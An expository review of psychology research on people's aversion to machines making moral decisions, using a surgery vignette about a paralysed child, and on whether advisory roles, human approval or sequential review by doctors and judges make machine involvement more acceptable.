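# Advisory roles and human oversight as remedies for moral aversion to machines

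## The objection to machine deciders and the proposed remedies

Moral aversion to machines is the tendency to judge a moral decision less acceptable because a machine makes it. Psychologists have found it in judgments about driving, parole, surgery and missile strikes, which makes it a practical problem for any hospital, court or army that wants to use software in such decisions. One proposed remedy is to keep a human in charge, so that the machine only advises, or chooses and a human approves. Another is to leave the decision with the machine and try to persuade people that it is good at the job.

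In one illustrative case, a car has hit a child named Jason. He is stable, but the accident damaged his spinal cord and he will probably stay paralysed for life. A new operation could repair the cord, but it has a 5% chance of killing him. The operation cannot wait, and nobody can reach his parents. Either Dr. Jones, a human doctor, or HealthComp, an autonomous computer system that works from statistics, could decide whether to operate. Dr. Jones could also decide after receiving HealthComp's recommendation.

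### Measuring the objection

The case comes from a set of experiments that the psychologists Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, published in 2018. They define the aversion as seeing moral decisions by machines as less acceptable than moral decisions by adult humans. Their main tool was the vignette experiment, in which people judge short written scenarios that differ only in the feature under test. Here the feature was the decider. In the six studies that establish the aversion, each participant read about a human or about a machine, never both (psychologists call this separate evaluation), and then rated three statements from 1, "strongly disagree", to 5, "strongly agree":

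- It is appropriate for this decider to make these decisions.
- This decider should be the one to make them.
- This decider should be forbidden from making them.

Bigman and Gray combined the scores on the three statements into one permissibility rating, reversing the third so that support for a ban lowers the rating. The acceptance gap is the human decider's rating minus the machine's.

In the driving study, participants rated a human driver at 4.33 and an autonomous program at 2.80 as the one to make life-and-death decisions on the road, a gap of 1.53 on a scale four points long. But the scenario had no stated outcome, and participants may have expected the program to kill more people. Bigman and Gray therefore specified the outcome in later studies. In one, a military drone over Baghdad spots a man who matches the description of a known terrorist. The decider orders a missile strike, which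 misses him and kills four children. Participants rated a human colonel at 2.77 and a computer at 1.65. In another, Jason's operation succeeds and he regains control of his body. Participants still rated Dr. Jones higher than the machine, 3.43 to 2.71.

| Decision | Machine | Human | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, no outcome given | 2.80 | 4.33 | 1.53 |
| Parole, no outcome given | 1.80 | 3.42 | 1.62 |
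| Surgery, child dies | 1.91 | 2.81 | 0.90 |
| Missile strike, children die | 1.69 | 2.97 | 1.28 |
| Same strike, no mention of compassion | 1.65 | 2.77 | 1.12 |
| Missile strike, good and bad outcomes combined | 1.90 | 3.53 | 1.63 |
| Surgery, child recovers | 2.71 | 3.43 | 0.72 |

The fifth row is more important than it appears. In the first version of the missile study, the text told participants that the colonel had a great capacity for compassion and that the computer had none, which came close to suggesting the objection to them. Bigman and Gray repeated the study without those lines, and the gap shrank only a little.

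When Bigman and Gray varied the outcome within a single missile study, the average rating across both deciders rose from 2.37 after a bad strike to 3.08 after a good one. The gap between human and machine did not change significantly, so fear of a bad result in the case at hand can't fully explain the gap. Such fear could still explain part of it, because one successful operation doesn't show a participant how often HealthComp gets such cases right, and the three statements are about "these decisions" in general.

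Some of the human ratings are also low. A colonel was rated 2.77, below the midpoint of the scale. The gap measures how much worse people think it is for a machine to decide, so it can be large even if they dislike both deciders.

Bigman and Gray argue that people are averse to machines making moral decisions because they think such decisions require a mind, which machines seem to lack. They define mind as agency (the capacity to think and plan) and experience (the capacity to feel). Their participants rated machines below humans on agency and close to the bottom of the scale on experience.

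This explanation has decent support but probably isn't complete. When Bigman and Gray controlled statistically for how much mind participants saw in the decider, the difference between human and machine was no longer significant in the two surgery studies and the failed missile strike. In the parole study and the larger missile study, part of the difference remained. People also mark down a human who seems to have less of a mind. In a further experiment without a machine, Bigman and Gray varied the description of a human colonel. Participants rated him 3.27 when the text gave him high agency and 2.71 when it gave him low agency, with a similar drop for low experience.

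Aversion to machine deciders might instead reflect concerns about their performance. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, a review by Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024), reports that people hold machines to a higher standard than humans. In one representative German sample, people thought human experts got 20 to 30% of their predictions about loan defaults or reoffending wrong, but wanted machines to get less than 10% wrong. But the review also reports that people seem less outraged when a machine discriminates than when a human does, and that groups that expect biased treatment from humans may be the least averse to machine deciders.

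Bigman and Gray acknowledge the limits of their data. Their participants were online workers in the United States and Canada who were paid 20 or 30 cents to judge emergencies involving strangers. All the dilemmas had grave stakes, and the studies did not test whether people object as much to machines making nonmoral decisions.

### From human alone to machine alone

Few machines make dangerous decisions with no human supervision. Bonnefon and colleagues suggest that fully autonomous driving may be one of the exceptions. Most real proposals fall between the doctor deciding alone and the computer deciding alone. The table below lists them in order, and its last column assumes that HealthComp favours operating.

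| Arrangement | In Jason's case | If Dr. Jones does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | Dr. Jones decides without HealthComp | No operation |
| Machine informs | HealthComp estimates the risks; Dr. Jones decides | No operation |
| Machine recommends | HealthComp advises operating; Dr. Jones decides | No operation |
| Human must approve | HealthComp chooses to operate; nothing happens until Dr. Jones signs | No operation |
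| Human may veto | HealthComp chooses to operate; Dr. Jones has a few minutes to stop it | The operation goes ahead |
| Machine alone | HealthComp chooses to operate; Dr. Jones has no part in it | The operation goes ahead |

When the machine informs or recommends, it has an advisory role, and the human makes the decision. When a human must approve, the machine has already picked an option, and the human's sign-off may take anywhere from two seconds to an hour. All four arrangements in the middle of the table produce hybrid decisions, in which human and machine both contribute and the human has final authority.

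The sharpest break in the list is between approval and veto. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe a required approval as a gate, where the process stops until somebody opens it, and a veto as a switch, which lets somebody interrupt a process that otherwise runs by itself. They reserve "human in the loop" for the person at the gate and call the person at the switch "on the loop". They also point out that an influential older scale of automation moves from approval to veto as if this were one more small step, although it reverses the effect of human inaction. If the doctor is distracted, an operation that requires approval is delayed, but one that the doctor can only veto goes ahead.

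The distinction between recommending and approving is much less clear, since nothing happens without Dr. Jones in either case. When HealthComp recommends, she weighs the options with its advice in mind, whereas when she approves, she says yes or no to an option it has picked. Military writers make the same distinction. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, distinguishes between a program that lists targets, from which a human chooses, and one that selects a single target for a human to approve.

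None of these arrangements depends on how capable the machine is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes this point about current AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Its own scale has five roles for the user, in order of increasing machine autonomy: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The paper treats the choice of role as a design decision, so even a highly capable system can be required to ask before every action. A hospital could therefore put the same HealthComp in any row of the table except the first.

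Putting a human in charge may not remove the objection. In four studies with 2,604 participants, Myers and Everett found a significant aversion even to machines that only give moral advice. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes this 2025 research.

Presenting the machine as an expert is a different kind of remedy. HealthComp can stay in the bottom row of the table, deciding alone, while the hospital tells people that the machine's decisions turn out well more often than the average doctor's. This ought to work if people object mainly to the machine's performance, but a better success rate does not address the objection that HealthComp has no mind. Bigman and Gray tested this remedy as well as the advisory role.

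### Gap closure, and what it leaves out

To compare ways of adding a human, it helps to have a single number for how much of the objection each one removes. Gap closure is the share of the acceptance gap that disappears when a human joins the machine's decision:

$$\text{gap closure} = \frac{\text{hybrid rating} - \text{machine rating}}{\text{human rating} - \text{machine rating}}$$

In an invented example, people rate a doctor alone 4.0, a computer alone 2.5, and a doctor advised by the computer (the hybrid) 3.7. The gap between doctor and computer is 1.5 points, and the hybrid recovers 1.2 of them, so closure is 1.2 / 1.5, or 80%. Closure would be 0% if people rated the hybrid no better than the computer alone, and 100% if they rated it as highly as the doctor alone. It would exceed 100% if they preferred a doctor with a computer to a doctor without one.

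Calculating closure requires all three ratings to concern the same case on the same scale, and an experiment that only asks people to pick their favourite decider doesn't provide them. Closure is also more sensitive to error when the gap is small. An error of 0.1 in the hybrid rating shifts closure by about 7 percentage points for the driving gap of 1.53 and by about 14 for the successful-surgery gap of 0.72.

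The bigger problem is that closure doesn't measure what anyone ends up deciding, because every term in the formula is an opinion about a described arrangement. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two hospitals each treat 100 children like Jason. Without HealthComp, the doctors in either hospital would operate on 50. HealthComp recommends operating on 80. In the first hospital, the doctors study each case before they look at the recommendation, and they operate on 55. In the second, they glance at the screen and sign, and they operate on 79. HealthComp has added 5 operations in the first hospital and 29 in the second. Yet a survey would probably describe both hospitals in the same words, "a doctor decides after receiving the computer's recommendation", and people who read the same words will give the same rating, so closure would be 80% in both.

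The hospitals differ in machine influence, meaning how much the machine's recommendation changes the final decision. Measuring it requires comparing that decision with what the humans would have decided without the recommendation, or with a different one, and data on acceptability cannot replace this comparison.

The second hospital is at risk of nominal oversight, meaning human review that exists in form but rarely changes the outcome, even when the machine is wrong. The formal arrangement doesn't rule this out, because under Baum and Laux's definition a mandatory sign-off keeps the human in the loop however routine the signature has become. They add that effective oversight also requires the human to have the capacity, information and authority to use that position. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that organisations can keep nominal oversight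 while losing the ability to scrutinise what the machine recommends, for instance when reviewers have too little time or evidence. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that oversight policies assume without examination that people can oversee algorithms effectively. According to *Humanwashing* (2026), academic papers, suppliers' promotion and deployed systems rarely make clear how human input is to become meaningful.

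That definition depends mainly on the words "even when the machine is wrong", because a low rate of overruling proves little by itself. If HealthComp errs in 5 cases out of 100, a careful doctor who catches four of the errors and accepts every other recommendation will overrule it 4% of the time, while a doctor who signs without reading will never overrule it. These rates look almost the same on a monthly report, so a reviewer can distinguish the two doctors only by checking how they handled the five cases that HealthComp got wrong.

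## Leaving the final decision to a doctor

Bigman and Gray tested the advisory role in the seventh of their nine studies, again using Jason's operation. They asked 100 people who should decide whether to operate and offered three answers: HealthComp, Dr. Jones, or Dr. Jones after receiving HealthComp's recommendation. Four people chose the computer, 32 chose the doctor, and 64 chose the doctor with the computer's advice. So 96 wanted a human to make the decision, but 68 gave the computer some part in it.

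Bigman and Gray conclude that most people are willing to involve machines in moral decisions as long as the machines don't make them. They also take the 32 votes for the doctor alone as a sign of how tenacious the aversion is, but this is less convincing because a single vote doesn't show the reason behind it. Some of the 32 may have objected to a computer's advice, while others may simply have thought that a competent doctor doesn't need it.

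### What the vote shows

Bigman and Gray report one statistical test of these numbers, a chi-square test against an even split. If people had no preference among the three answers, about 33 would pick each. The test squares each count's distance from 33.3, divides by 33.3 and adds up the results:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(4-33.3)^2}{33.3} + \frac{(32-33.3)^2}{33.3} + \frac{(64-33.3)^2}{33.3} \approx 25.8 + 0.1 + 28.2$$

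Without rounding, this comes to 54.08. With three possible answers, a value above 13.8 would occur less than once in a thousand times if people had no preference, so the test rejects an even split.

The statistic doesn't show that people prefer an advised doctor to an unadvised one. Nearly half of it comes from the fact that only four people chose the computer. If 48 people had chosen the unadvised doctor, 48 the advised doctor and 4 the computer, the statistic would still be 38.7, far beyond the threshold, even though people would have chosen the two doctors equally often.

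The relevant comparison for the advisory role is among the 96 people who wanted a human to decide. Of these, 64 preferred the advised doctor and 32 did not, whereas an even split would be 48 each. The same test gives 10.7 for this comparison, with a p-value of about 0.001, so the preference for the advised doctor is unlikely to be chance. The size of the preference is much less certain because the sample is small. The share who preferred the advised doctor was two thirds, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 75%.

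The more serious doubts are about the design. The advised doctor is a compromise between the other two answers, and people often choose a compromise when they have no firm view. It also sounds like the doctor plus something extra. *How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids* (Nurek and Kostopoulou, 2023) describes earlier research in which people preferred a decision strategy that uses all the available information to one that uses only two or three items. Somebody with that preference would pick the advised doctor without having any particular opinion about machines.

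Participants also chose one of the three deciders, whereas Bigman and Gray's other surgery studies had participants rate permissibility. Someone who chose the advised doctor could have considered it the best of three poor options or found all three acceptable. Without ratings, we can't calculate how much the advisory role narrows the gap in permissibility between human and machine. Participants also saw all three deciders together (joint evaluation), whereas each participant in the studies that established the aversion saw only one.

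The evidence also comes from a single case, and participants never learned whether Dr. Jones follows HealthComp's advice. Some may have imagined that she glances at the recommendation and then decides for herself, and others that she does what the computer suggests.

Bigman and Gray call the result "relatively inconclusive" and say they included it for transparency. The sample size of 100 came from an earlier study that they dropped from the paper during peer review.

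### A doctor improves on the machine alone

Later medical research is mostly about diagnosis and ordinary treatment, not a decision to risk a child's life, so it is only indirect evidence about moral aversion. But like Study 7, it found that people much prefer a machine working with a doctor to a machine working alone.

In 2020, Lennartz, Dratsch and colleagues surveyed 229 patients who had come to the University Hospital Cologne for a CT or MRI scan (*Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow*, 2021). On a scale from 1 to 5, the patients rated their comfort with AI in diagnosis at 3.90 if a physician supervised it and at 1.64 if nobody did. For treatment planning, the ratings were 3.77 and 1.57. The format may have contributed to these large differences, since every patient answered both questions and could see the contrast, but it is unlikely to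 explain them entirely.

The Cologne patients also had more reason than online volunteers to take the questions seriously, since nearly two thirds had had a cancer diagnosis. Their acceptance of AI was lower for severe conditions (2.97) than for mild ones (3.77), which suggests that objections would be, if anything, stronger in a case like Jason's.

Other surveys also found that people accept AI more readily when it assists than when it acts alone. *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust* (Chen and Cui, 2025) cites one in which 94% of patients would accept AI assistance in skin cancer screening but only 41% would accept AI on its own. In another, on neurosurgery, fewer than half (47.7%) accepted assisted operations, and 17.7% accepted fully automated ones.

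In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) measured how much people value having a clinician present compared with other improvements. They asked 3,000 US adults to imagine visiting a clinic where a booth photographs their rash and an AI model makes an initial diagnosis. Each person chose one visit from each of six pairs. The visits varied randomly in whether a clinician was present, how accurate the AI was, who had certified it and what data its developers had trained it on.

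A clinician's presence raised the chance that people chose a visit by 18.4 percentage points, and approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised it by 11.1. Improving the AI's performance from worse than a general practitioner's to about the same added 19.1 points, and making it better than a specialist's added 32.5. For a rash, at least, better accuracy can increase acceptance as much as a clinician's presence does. But people were told only that a clinician was present during the visit, not whether the clinician checked the diagnosis.

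*Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) makes the strongest claim for the advisory role. It attributes patients' resistance mainly to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will miss what is particular about them. In the paper's ninth study, when the AI only supported a physician's decision, people accepted the assisted physician about as readily as a physician alone, which would be a gap closure of around 100%.

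This may not carry over to Jason. Longoni and colleagues also found that the resistance disappeared when people judged care for somebody else, yet Bigman and Gray's participants objected to a computer deciding on an operation for a stranger's child. Something besides uniqueness neglect must therefore be behind the moral aversion, and a remedy for one may not work for the other. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) also reanalysed the data on resistance and found that people preferred the human provider only when the human and the machine had performed equally well in the past, and preferred the machine when it had done better.

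### A machine can cost the doctor trust

The Cologne and rash results don't show how a doctor advised by a machine compares with a doctor who uses no machine. Chen and Cui tested this in June 2024 with 1,762 US adults who matched the population on gender, age and political affiliation. Everyone read that they had moderate symptoms and were thinking of seeing Doctor M, who had average experience and expertise. One group read nothing more. A second group also read that Doctor M doesn't use AI at all. A third read that Doctor M makes moderate use of AI, such as ChatGPT, to assess symptoms and choose treatments, and a fourth read that the doctor uses it extensively.

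Chen and Cui then asked how likely people were to seek this doctor's help and converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.50 when the description didn't mention AI, 0.34 when the doctor used it moderately and 0.30 when the doctor used it extensively. People also trusted the doctor less, both as a person and as a professional. In a statistical analysis, this loss of trust accounted for part of the drop in willingness to seek help. Age, gender, education and political party made little difference. People who often used AI themselves reacted less strongly, though they too trusted the doctor less.

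The doctor who used no AI received the highest score, 0.63. Chen and Cui's main estimate combines the group that read about this doctor with the group that read nothing about AI, and compares both with the two groups whose doctor used it. This makes disclosure appear to lower scores more than it would for most doctors, who currently say nothing about AI. For them, the relevant drop is from 0.50 to 0.34, still about a third.

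Some of this could be due to the mention of ChatGPT. Chen and Cui suggest that patients may question the judgment of a doctor who relies on a general-purpose chatbot instead of a tool built for medicine. They also point out that people have had years to get used to older medical software such as image readers.

A later experiment makes it less likely that the chatbot explanation is complete. In January 2025, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 US adults an advertisement for a family doctor. The advertisement either did not mention AI or said that the doctor used it for diagnosis, treatment or administration, without naming a product. Willingness to make an appointment was 3.61 out of 5 without AI and 3.16 with diagnostic AI. That would be a drop of 0.11 on Chen and Cui's scale, compared with the drop of 0.16 they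 found for moderate use. Participants also rated the doctors who used AI as less competent, less trustworthy and less empathic, although most of these effects were small.

In the administrative condition, the doctor used AI for paperwork and not for diagnosis, yet willingness to book still fell to 3.32. The difference between administrative and diagnostic use was not statistically significant. An objection to machines making decisions can't explain the drop in the administrative condition. People seem to infer something about the doctor, perhaps that the doctor will be less attentive or is cutting costs, and giving the doctor the final say doesn't change that inference.

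The same thing happens outside medicine. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a paper on how readers judge research summaries, describes 13 experiments in which Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted individuals and organisations less after learning of their AI use. The paper also cites a study by Rae, in which labelling a text's author as having used AI did not change how much participants trusted the quality of the text, but made them think less of the author.

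### Two different baselines

People like a machine better once a doctor is in charge of it, and like a doctor less once a machine is involved. Both findings hold if people rank a doctor advised by a machine above a machine alone but below a doctor alone.

In the invented ratings that illustrated gap closure, the computer got 2.5, the doctor advised by a computer 3.7 and the unaided doctor 4.0. A researcher who tested only the computer and the advised doctor would report that human control raises acceptance by 1.2 points, while one who tested only the two doctors would report that AI advice lowers it by 0.3. The gap closure is 80% because the advised doctor gains 1.2 of the 1.5 points that separate the computer from the unaided doctor, and the remaining 0.3 is the loss the second researcher would report.

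| Study and measure | Machine alone | Doctor with machine | Doctor alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigman and Gray, share choosing each | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Lennartz and colleagues, comfort with AI in diagnosis (1 to 5) | 1.64 | 3.90 | Not asked |
| Chen and Cui, intention to seek help (0 to 1) | Not asked | 0.34 for moderate use | 0.50 with AI unmentioned |
| Reis and colleagues, willingness to book (1 to 5) | Not asked | 3.16 for diagnostic use | 3.61 with AI unmentioned |

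Few experiments include both comparisons, but one by Juravle and colleagues, summarised in *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Rojahn, Palu and colleagues, 2023), comes close. Participants read about a first diagnosis and then a second one, each from either a human or an AI doctor. When a human confirmed the AI's diagnosis, trust in the diagnosis went up. When an AI confirmed the human's diagnosis, trust hardly changed. In Rojahn and colleagues' own survey, 203 Americans split almost evenly on whether they would trust their doctor to use AI for a diagnosis.

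Sometimes people rate the combination above the doctor alone. At the University Hospital Basel, patients at high risk of melanoma had their skin checked by a dermatologist and by AI. According to HCPLive's *dermatologists patients divided on augmented intelligence for melanoma screening*, they rated the safety of AI alone at 7.7, the dermatologist alone at 9.1 and the dermatologist with AI at 9.5. The gap-closure formula gives (9.5 − 7.7) / (9.1 − 7.7), or about 129%, although these ratings measure safety, not acceptability. The patients had been through the screening themselves, had good reason to want a second look at every mole, and were judging a specialised tool, whereas Chen and Cui's participants had only one sentence about ChatGPT to base their judgments on.

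The most similar recent study to Study 7 found the opposite preference. In November 2025, Kirchberger (2026), in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, asked 524 US adults which arrangement they would trust most for a complex diagnosis. Most (62.8%) chose a doctor relying only on their own expertise, while 26.7% chose a doctor who makes the diagnosis first and then uses AI to confirm it, and 7.8% chose an AI diagnosis that a doctor reviews. The two combined arrangements together received little more than half as many votes as the doctor alone, whereas in Bigman and Gray's study twice as many people wanted the advised doctor as the doctor alone.

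Attitudes may have hardened between 2018 and 2025, but the two surveys differ too much to show it. Kirchberger asked about trust in a diagnosis, while Bigman and Gray asked who should make a dangerous decision. Kirchberger's respondents were an online convenience sample, about two thirds male and fairly well off. They also weren't offered a machine-only answer, and a doctor advised by a machine may look less appealing without that alternative.

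Kirchberger's results weaken the suspicion that an option in Study 7 won votes because it was a compromise. On Kirchberger's list, the compromise between no AI and AI first was a doctor who consults AI second, and it lost heavily. A middle position evidently doesn't guarantee votes, although it could still have helped in Study 7.

Reviews of this literature haven't settled on a single estimate of the effect of involving a machine. *Exploring Primary Care Patients’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a synthesis of qualitative research, concludes that patients accept AI as a support tool but strongly prefer to have a physician involved. This mainly compares a doctor using AI with AI alone. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) find that earlier experiments comparing a doctor using AI with a doctor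 alone had inconsistent results, and they suspect that the results depend on how the AI helps.

The right comparison for a hospital depends on what it does now. Bracic and colleagues mention a tool that the FDA has cleared to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, with a technician operating it and no specialist interpreting the result. A clinic that uses such a tool could expect patients to welcome the addition of an ophthalmologist. But most hospitals considering something like HealthComp already have doctors making the decisions. For them, the advisory role introduces a machine, and on Chen and Cui's evidence that may make patients less willing to come, even though the same patients would object far more to the machine alone.

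### When the doctor and the machine disagree

Most of these studies leave out whether the doctor follows the machine's advice. Advice changes a decision only when it differs from what the doctor would otherwise have done, so a patient's view of such disagreements is a good indication of how much machine influence the patient would accept.

Lennartz and colleagues asked the Cologne patients whose diagnosis should prevail if the physician and the AI disagreed. Of the 229 patients, 153 (66.8%) chose the physician's, 6 (2.6%) chose the AI's, 56 were undecided and 14 gave no answer. The paper's abstract reports 96.2% for the physician, but that figure excludes the 70 patients who chose neither. Although almost a third of the sample did not choose the physician, hardly anyone chose the AI, which suggests that many patients accept its advice on the understanding that the doctor can ignore it.

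British participants were much less happy when a doctor actually ignored the computer's advice. Nurek and Kostopoulou asked 730 UK adults to imagine seeing a family doctor about stomach pain and constipation. The doctor consults a computer program approved by the National Health Service. It lists several possible causes, most of them harmless and one serious, and recommends a test to rule out the serious one. The doctor follows the recommendation in some versions and ignores it in others.

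When the test was non-invasive, participants who didn't yet know their diagnosis were about 20 points more satisfied, on a 100-point scale, with a doctor who followed the program's advice than with one who went against it. Once they knew the diagnosis, the difference was about 17 points if the illness was harmless and 31 if it was serious. More worried participants were less satisfied with a doctor who went against the program, but worry made no difference to their opinion of a doctor who followed it. Only about 6% thought that doctors should never use such programs. But every version of the story included the program, so the experiment can't show whether consulting it reduced trust in the doctor.

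The British and German answers may differ because the participants considered different situations. In Cologne the question was abstract, and patients may have assumed that a physician who disagrees with a computer has a good reason. The British participants considered a doctor who had been told of a possible serious illness and decided against testing for it. Nurek and Kostopoulou also describe earlier experiments in which people blamed a doctor less for a mistake if the doctor had followed a computer's wrong advice, so doctors may have a self-interested reason to follow the computer.

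The British experiment can't separate obedience to the machine from thoroughness, because the program always recommended an extra test, so a doctor who followed it was also being more careful. Contrary to what Nurek and Kostopoulou had predicted, participants were even more satisfied when the recommended test was invasive, which suggests that participants valued having a possible illness taken seriously. To find out whether people want doctors to follow the machine as such, an experiment would need a program that advises against a test the doctor wants to order. Dr. Jones has no option comparably cautious to ordering an extra test, because Jason faces a serious risk whether or not she operates.

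## What kind of help the machine gives, and when

A machine can help a doctor in very different ways. In Jason's case, HealthComp could outline the damaged part of the spinal cord on a scan and leave everything else to Dr. Jones. It could propose an answer, such as "operate". It could give an opinion on the moral question of whether a 5% risk of killing a child is worth taking to spare him a life of paralysis. Or it could give no advice on the choice and check that the hospital follows its own rules, such as those on operating when nobody can reach the parents.

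People react quite differently to these kinds of help, even though a survey could describe most of them as "advice" and Dr. Jones could have the final say in every case. Their objections don't simply increase with the machine's power.

### Showing the evidence or proposing an answer

Schaffernak and colleagues tested whether patients' trust in a doctor who uses AI depends on what the AI does. In spring 2025, 489 people in Germany, most of them employees studying part-time, imagined four visits to an eye doctor: a screening for diabetic eye disease, an emergency with a detached retina, a glaucoma check-up and a prediction of health risks from images of the eye. In each story the doctor examined images of the retina, made a diagnosis and gave advice. Only the software differed:

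- With no AI, the doctor interpreted the images alone.
- With descriptive support, the software highlighted features in the images, and the doctor worked out what they meant.
- With diagnostic support, the software also suggested a preliminary diagnosis, which the doctor reviewed before making the final one.

Each participant read the same version for all four visits. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the doctor's decisions averaged 5.28 without AI, 5.37 with descriptive support and 5.00 with diagnostic support. Suggesting a diagnosis therefore lowered trust by about 0.3 points, while highlighting did not lower it. Participants also considered the doctor less trustworthy with diagnostic support (4.93) than with descriptive support (5.40).

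These effects are small. A score of 5.00 is still one point above the middle of the scale. As a share of the scale, the loss of 0.28 points relative to a doctor without AI is less than half the drop that Reis and colleagues found when a family doctor advertised diagnostic AI. The situations may explain some of this difference, because the German participants imagined they were already in the consulting room, whereas someone reading an advertisement can easily pick another doctor.

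Diagnostic support had no reliable effect on whether people would follow the doctor's advice. Willingness averaged 5.42 with diagnostic support, 5.62 with descriptive support and 5.55 without AI, and differences of this size could easily be due to chance. But every story ended with a worrying finding that called for action, and a patient told that their retina is detaching will probably accept treatment even from a doctor they trust slightly less. Schaffernak and colleagues suggest that the kind of support might matter more if the doctor had found nothing wrong and recommended no treatment, because a patient who doubts that advice could lose a chance to catch a disease early.

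Participants' comments suggest two reasons for the lower trust in diagnostic support. They expected a machine's diagnosis to be worse than a doctor's, because a diagnosis depends on the whole patient, not only an image. They also thought a wrong diagnosis would mislead the doctor more than a badly placed highlight would. This second worry is about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough. One participant imagined a stressed doctor passing on the AI's recommendation to get through the day's work.

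### Before or after the doctor's own judgement

If patients worry that the machine will sway the doctor, having her decide before she sees its output should help. Several participants in the first experiment proposed this.

In concurrent review, the doctor opens the images with the AI's output already beside them, studies both together and decides. Sequential review has more steps:

1. The doctor studies the images without the AI's output.
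2. She reaches her own diagnosis and states or records it.
3. She looks at what the AI found.
4. She compares the two, then keeps her diagnosis or changes it.

Radiologists already use both procedures. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, calls software a "concurrent reader" if its results are available while the radiologist interprets the scan, and a "second reader" if the radiologist turns it on afterwards. The guide also describes a third use, in which AI is the "first reader" and the radiologist only checks its results. This amounts to human sign-off, and no such system was licensed for clinical use when the guide appeared.

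The first German experiment used concurrent review. The second ran from June to October 2025 with 570 people. In it, Schaffernak and colleagues combined each kind of support with each procedure and again included a doctor working without AI.

| How the doctor used AI | Trust, first experiment | Trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5.28 | 5.17 |
| Highlights, seen together with the images | 5.37 | 5.51 |
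| Suggested diagnosis, seen together with the images | 5.00 | 4.87 |
| Highlights, seen after the doctor's own judgement | Not tested | 5.54 |
| Suggested diagnosis, seen after the doctor's own judgement | Not tested | 5.35 |

A suggested diagnosis scored 0.64 points below highlights when the doctor saw the output together with the images. The difference was only 0.19 points, too small to distinguish from chance, when the doctor judged first. The effect of the kind of support therefore depended on the timing (a statistical interaction). Compared with the doctor without AI, the doctor who judged first and then looked at a suggested diagnosis did no worse, and the doctor who used highlights did better with either timing.

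Willingness to follow the advice again changed less. With help shown alongside the images, it was lower for a suggested diagnosis (5.38) than for highlights (5.89), but not reliably lower than for a doctor without AI (5.54). The interaction between type of help and timing was also not statistically significant.

These results help explain some of the disagreement among earlier studies. The doctor in Chen and Cui's study, who lost a good deal of trust, used AI for diagnostic support, assessing symptoms and choosing treatments. In Kirchberger's survey, a doctor who diagnoses first and then consults AI got more than three times as many votes as an AI diagnosis that a doctor reviews. Doctors who used AI only for paperwork also lost bookings, which fits less well because such software doesn't influence a diagnosis.

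Judging first may not fully explain the improvement, because the doctor in the sequential stories also told the patient her opinion before she consulted the AI. One participant said the AI was reassuring only because the doctors had stated their diagnosis beforehand. A doctor who silently forms a view before consulting the AI might get less credit. Patients may also miss the order of events. About one in eight survey respondents gave the wrong answer when asked about it. Schaffernak and colleagues left them out of the main analysis, although including them didn't change the pattern. The participants were also about 25 on average, much younger than most glaucoma patients.

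The stories left out what the AI found and whether the doctor changed her mind, so participants' trust was a reaction to the procedure, not to the machine's influence on the decision.

However, sequential review makes the machine's influence easier to measure. Step 2 records the doctor's unaided diagnosis, so a hospital could count how often doctors change it after step 3 and how often the change is for the better. Concurrent review produces no unaided diagnosis to compare with the final one. The record from step 2 is imperfect because a doctor who knows that software will check her work may take less care over her first judgement.

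The main drawback of having radiologists read a scan before they see the AI's output is that it takes longer. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, a 2023 review of research on lung scans, found that AI lengthened reporting when radiologists read the scan first and shortened it when they saw the output together with the scan. Hospitals often buy such software to save time, so they have a reason to show both together, even though patients trust that procedure less. But they may also care about lawsuits. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a study in which mock jurors' views of a radiologist's liability depended on how AI fitted into the work.

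### Gathering information for a judge

In *Algorithms in the court*, Barysė and Sarel (2023) divided the judge's task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing among possible decisions, and implementing the decision by writing it up. In 2021 they asked 269 Lithuanians how much automation at each stage would best ensure a fair verdict. The five answers ran from no automation to full automation, each with a short description of what it would mean at that stage.

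| Stage | Most popular answer | Chose it | Wanted less automation | Wanted more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The program searches by keyword and highlights what is relevant; the judge selects | 39.4% | 29.7% | 29.0% |
| Analysing it | The program analyses; the judge interprets the analysis and relates it to the outcome | 48.7% | 14.1% | 36.4% |
| Choosing a decision | Both evaluate the options; the judge may consider the program's proposals | 48.7% | 15.6% | 35.7% |
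| Implementing it | The program drafts the decision and its reasons; the judge accepts, edits or replaces the draft | 45.7% | 17.8% | 35.7% |

People most often chose the middle level of automation for gathering information and the level below, which Barysė and Sarel call "low", for the other three stages. On average, they preferred about half a level less automation at those stages than for gathering information. Barysė and Sarel suggest that search engines have made people comfortable with automated searching. They also suggest that people may expect a judge who has already formed an opinion to look only for evidence that supports it, in which case a program might search more fairly.

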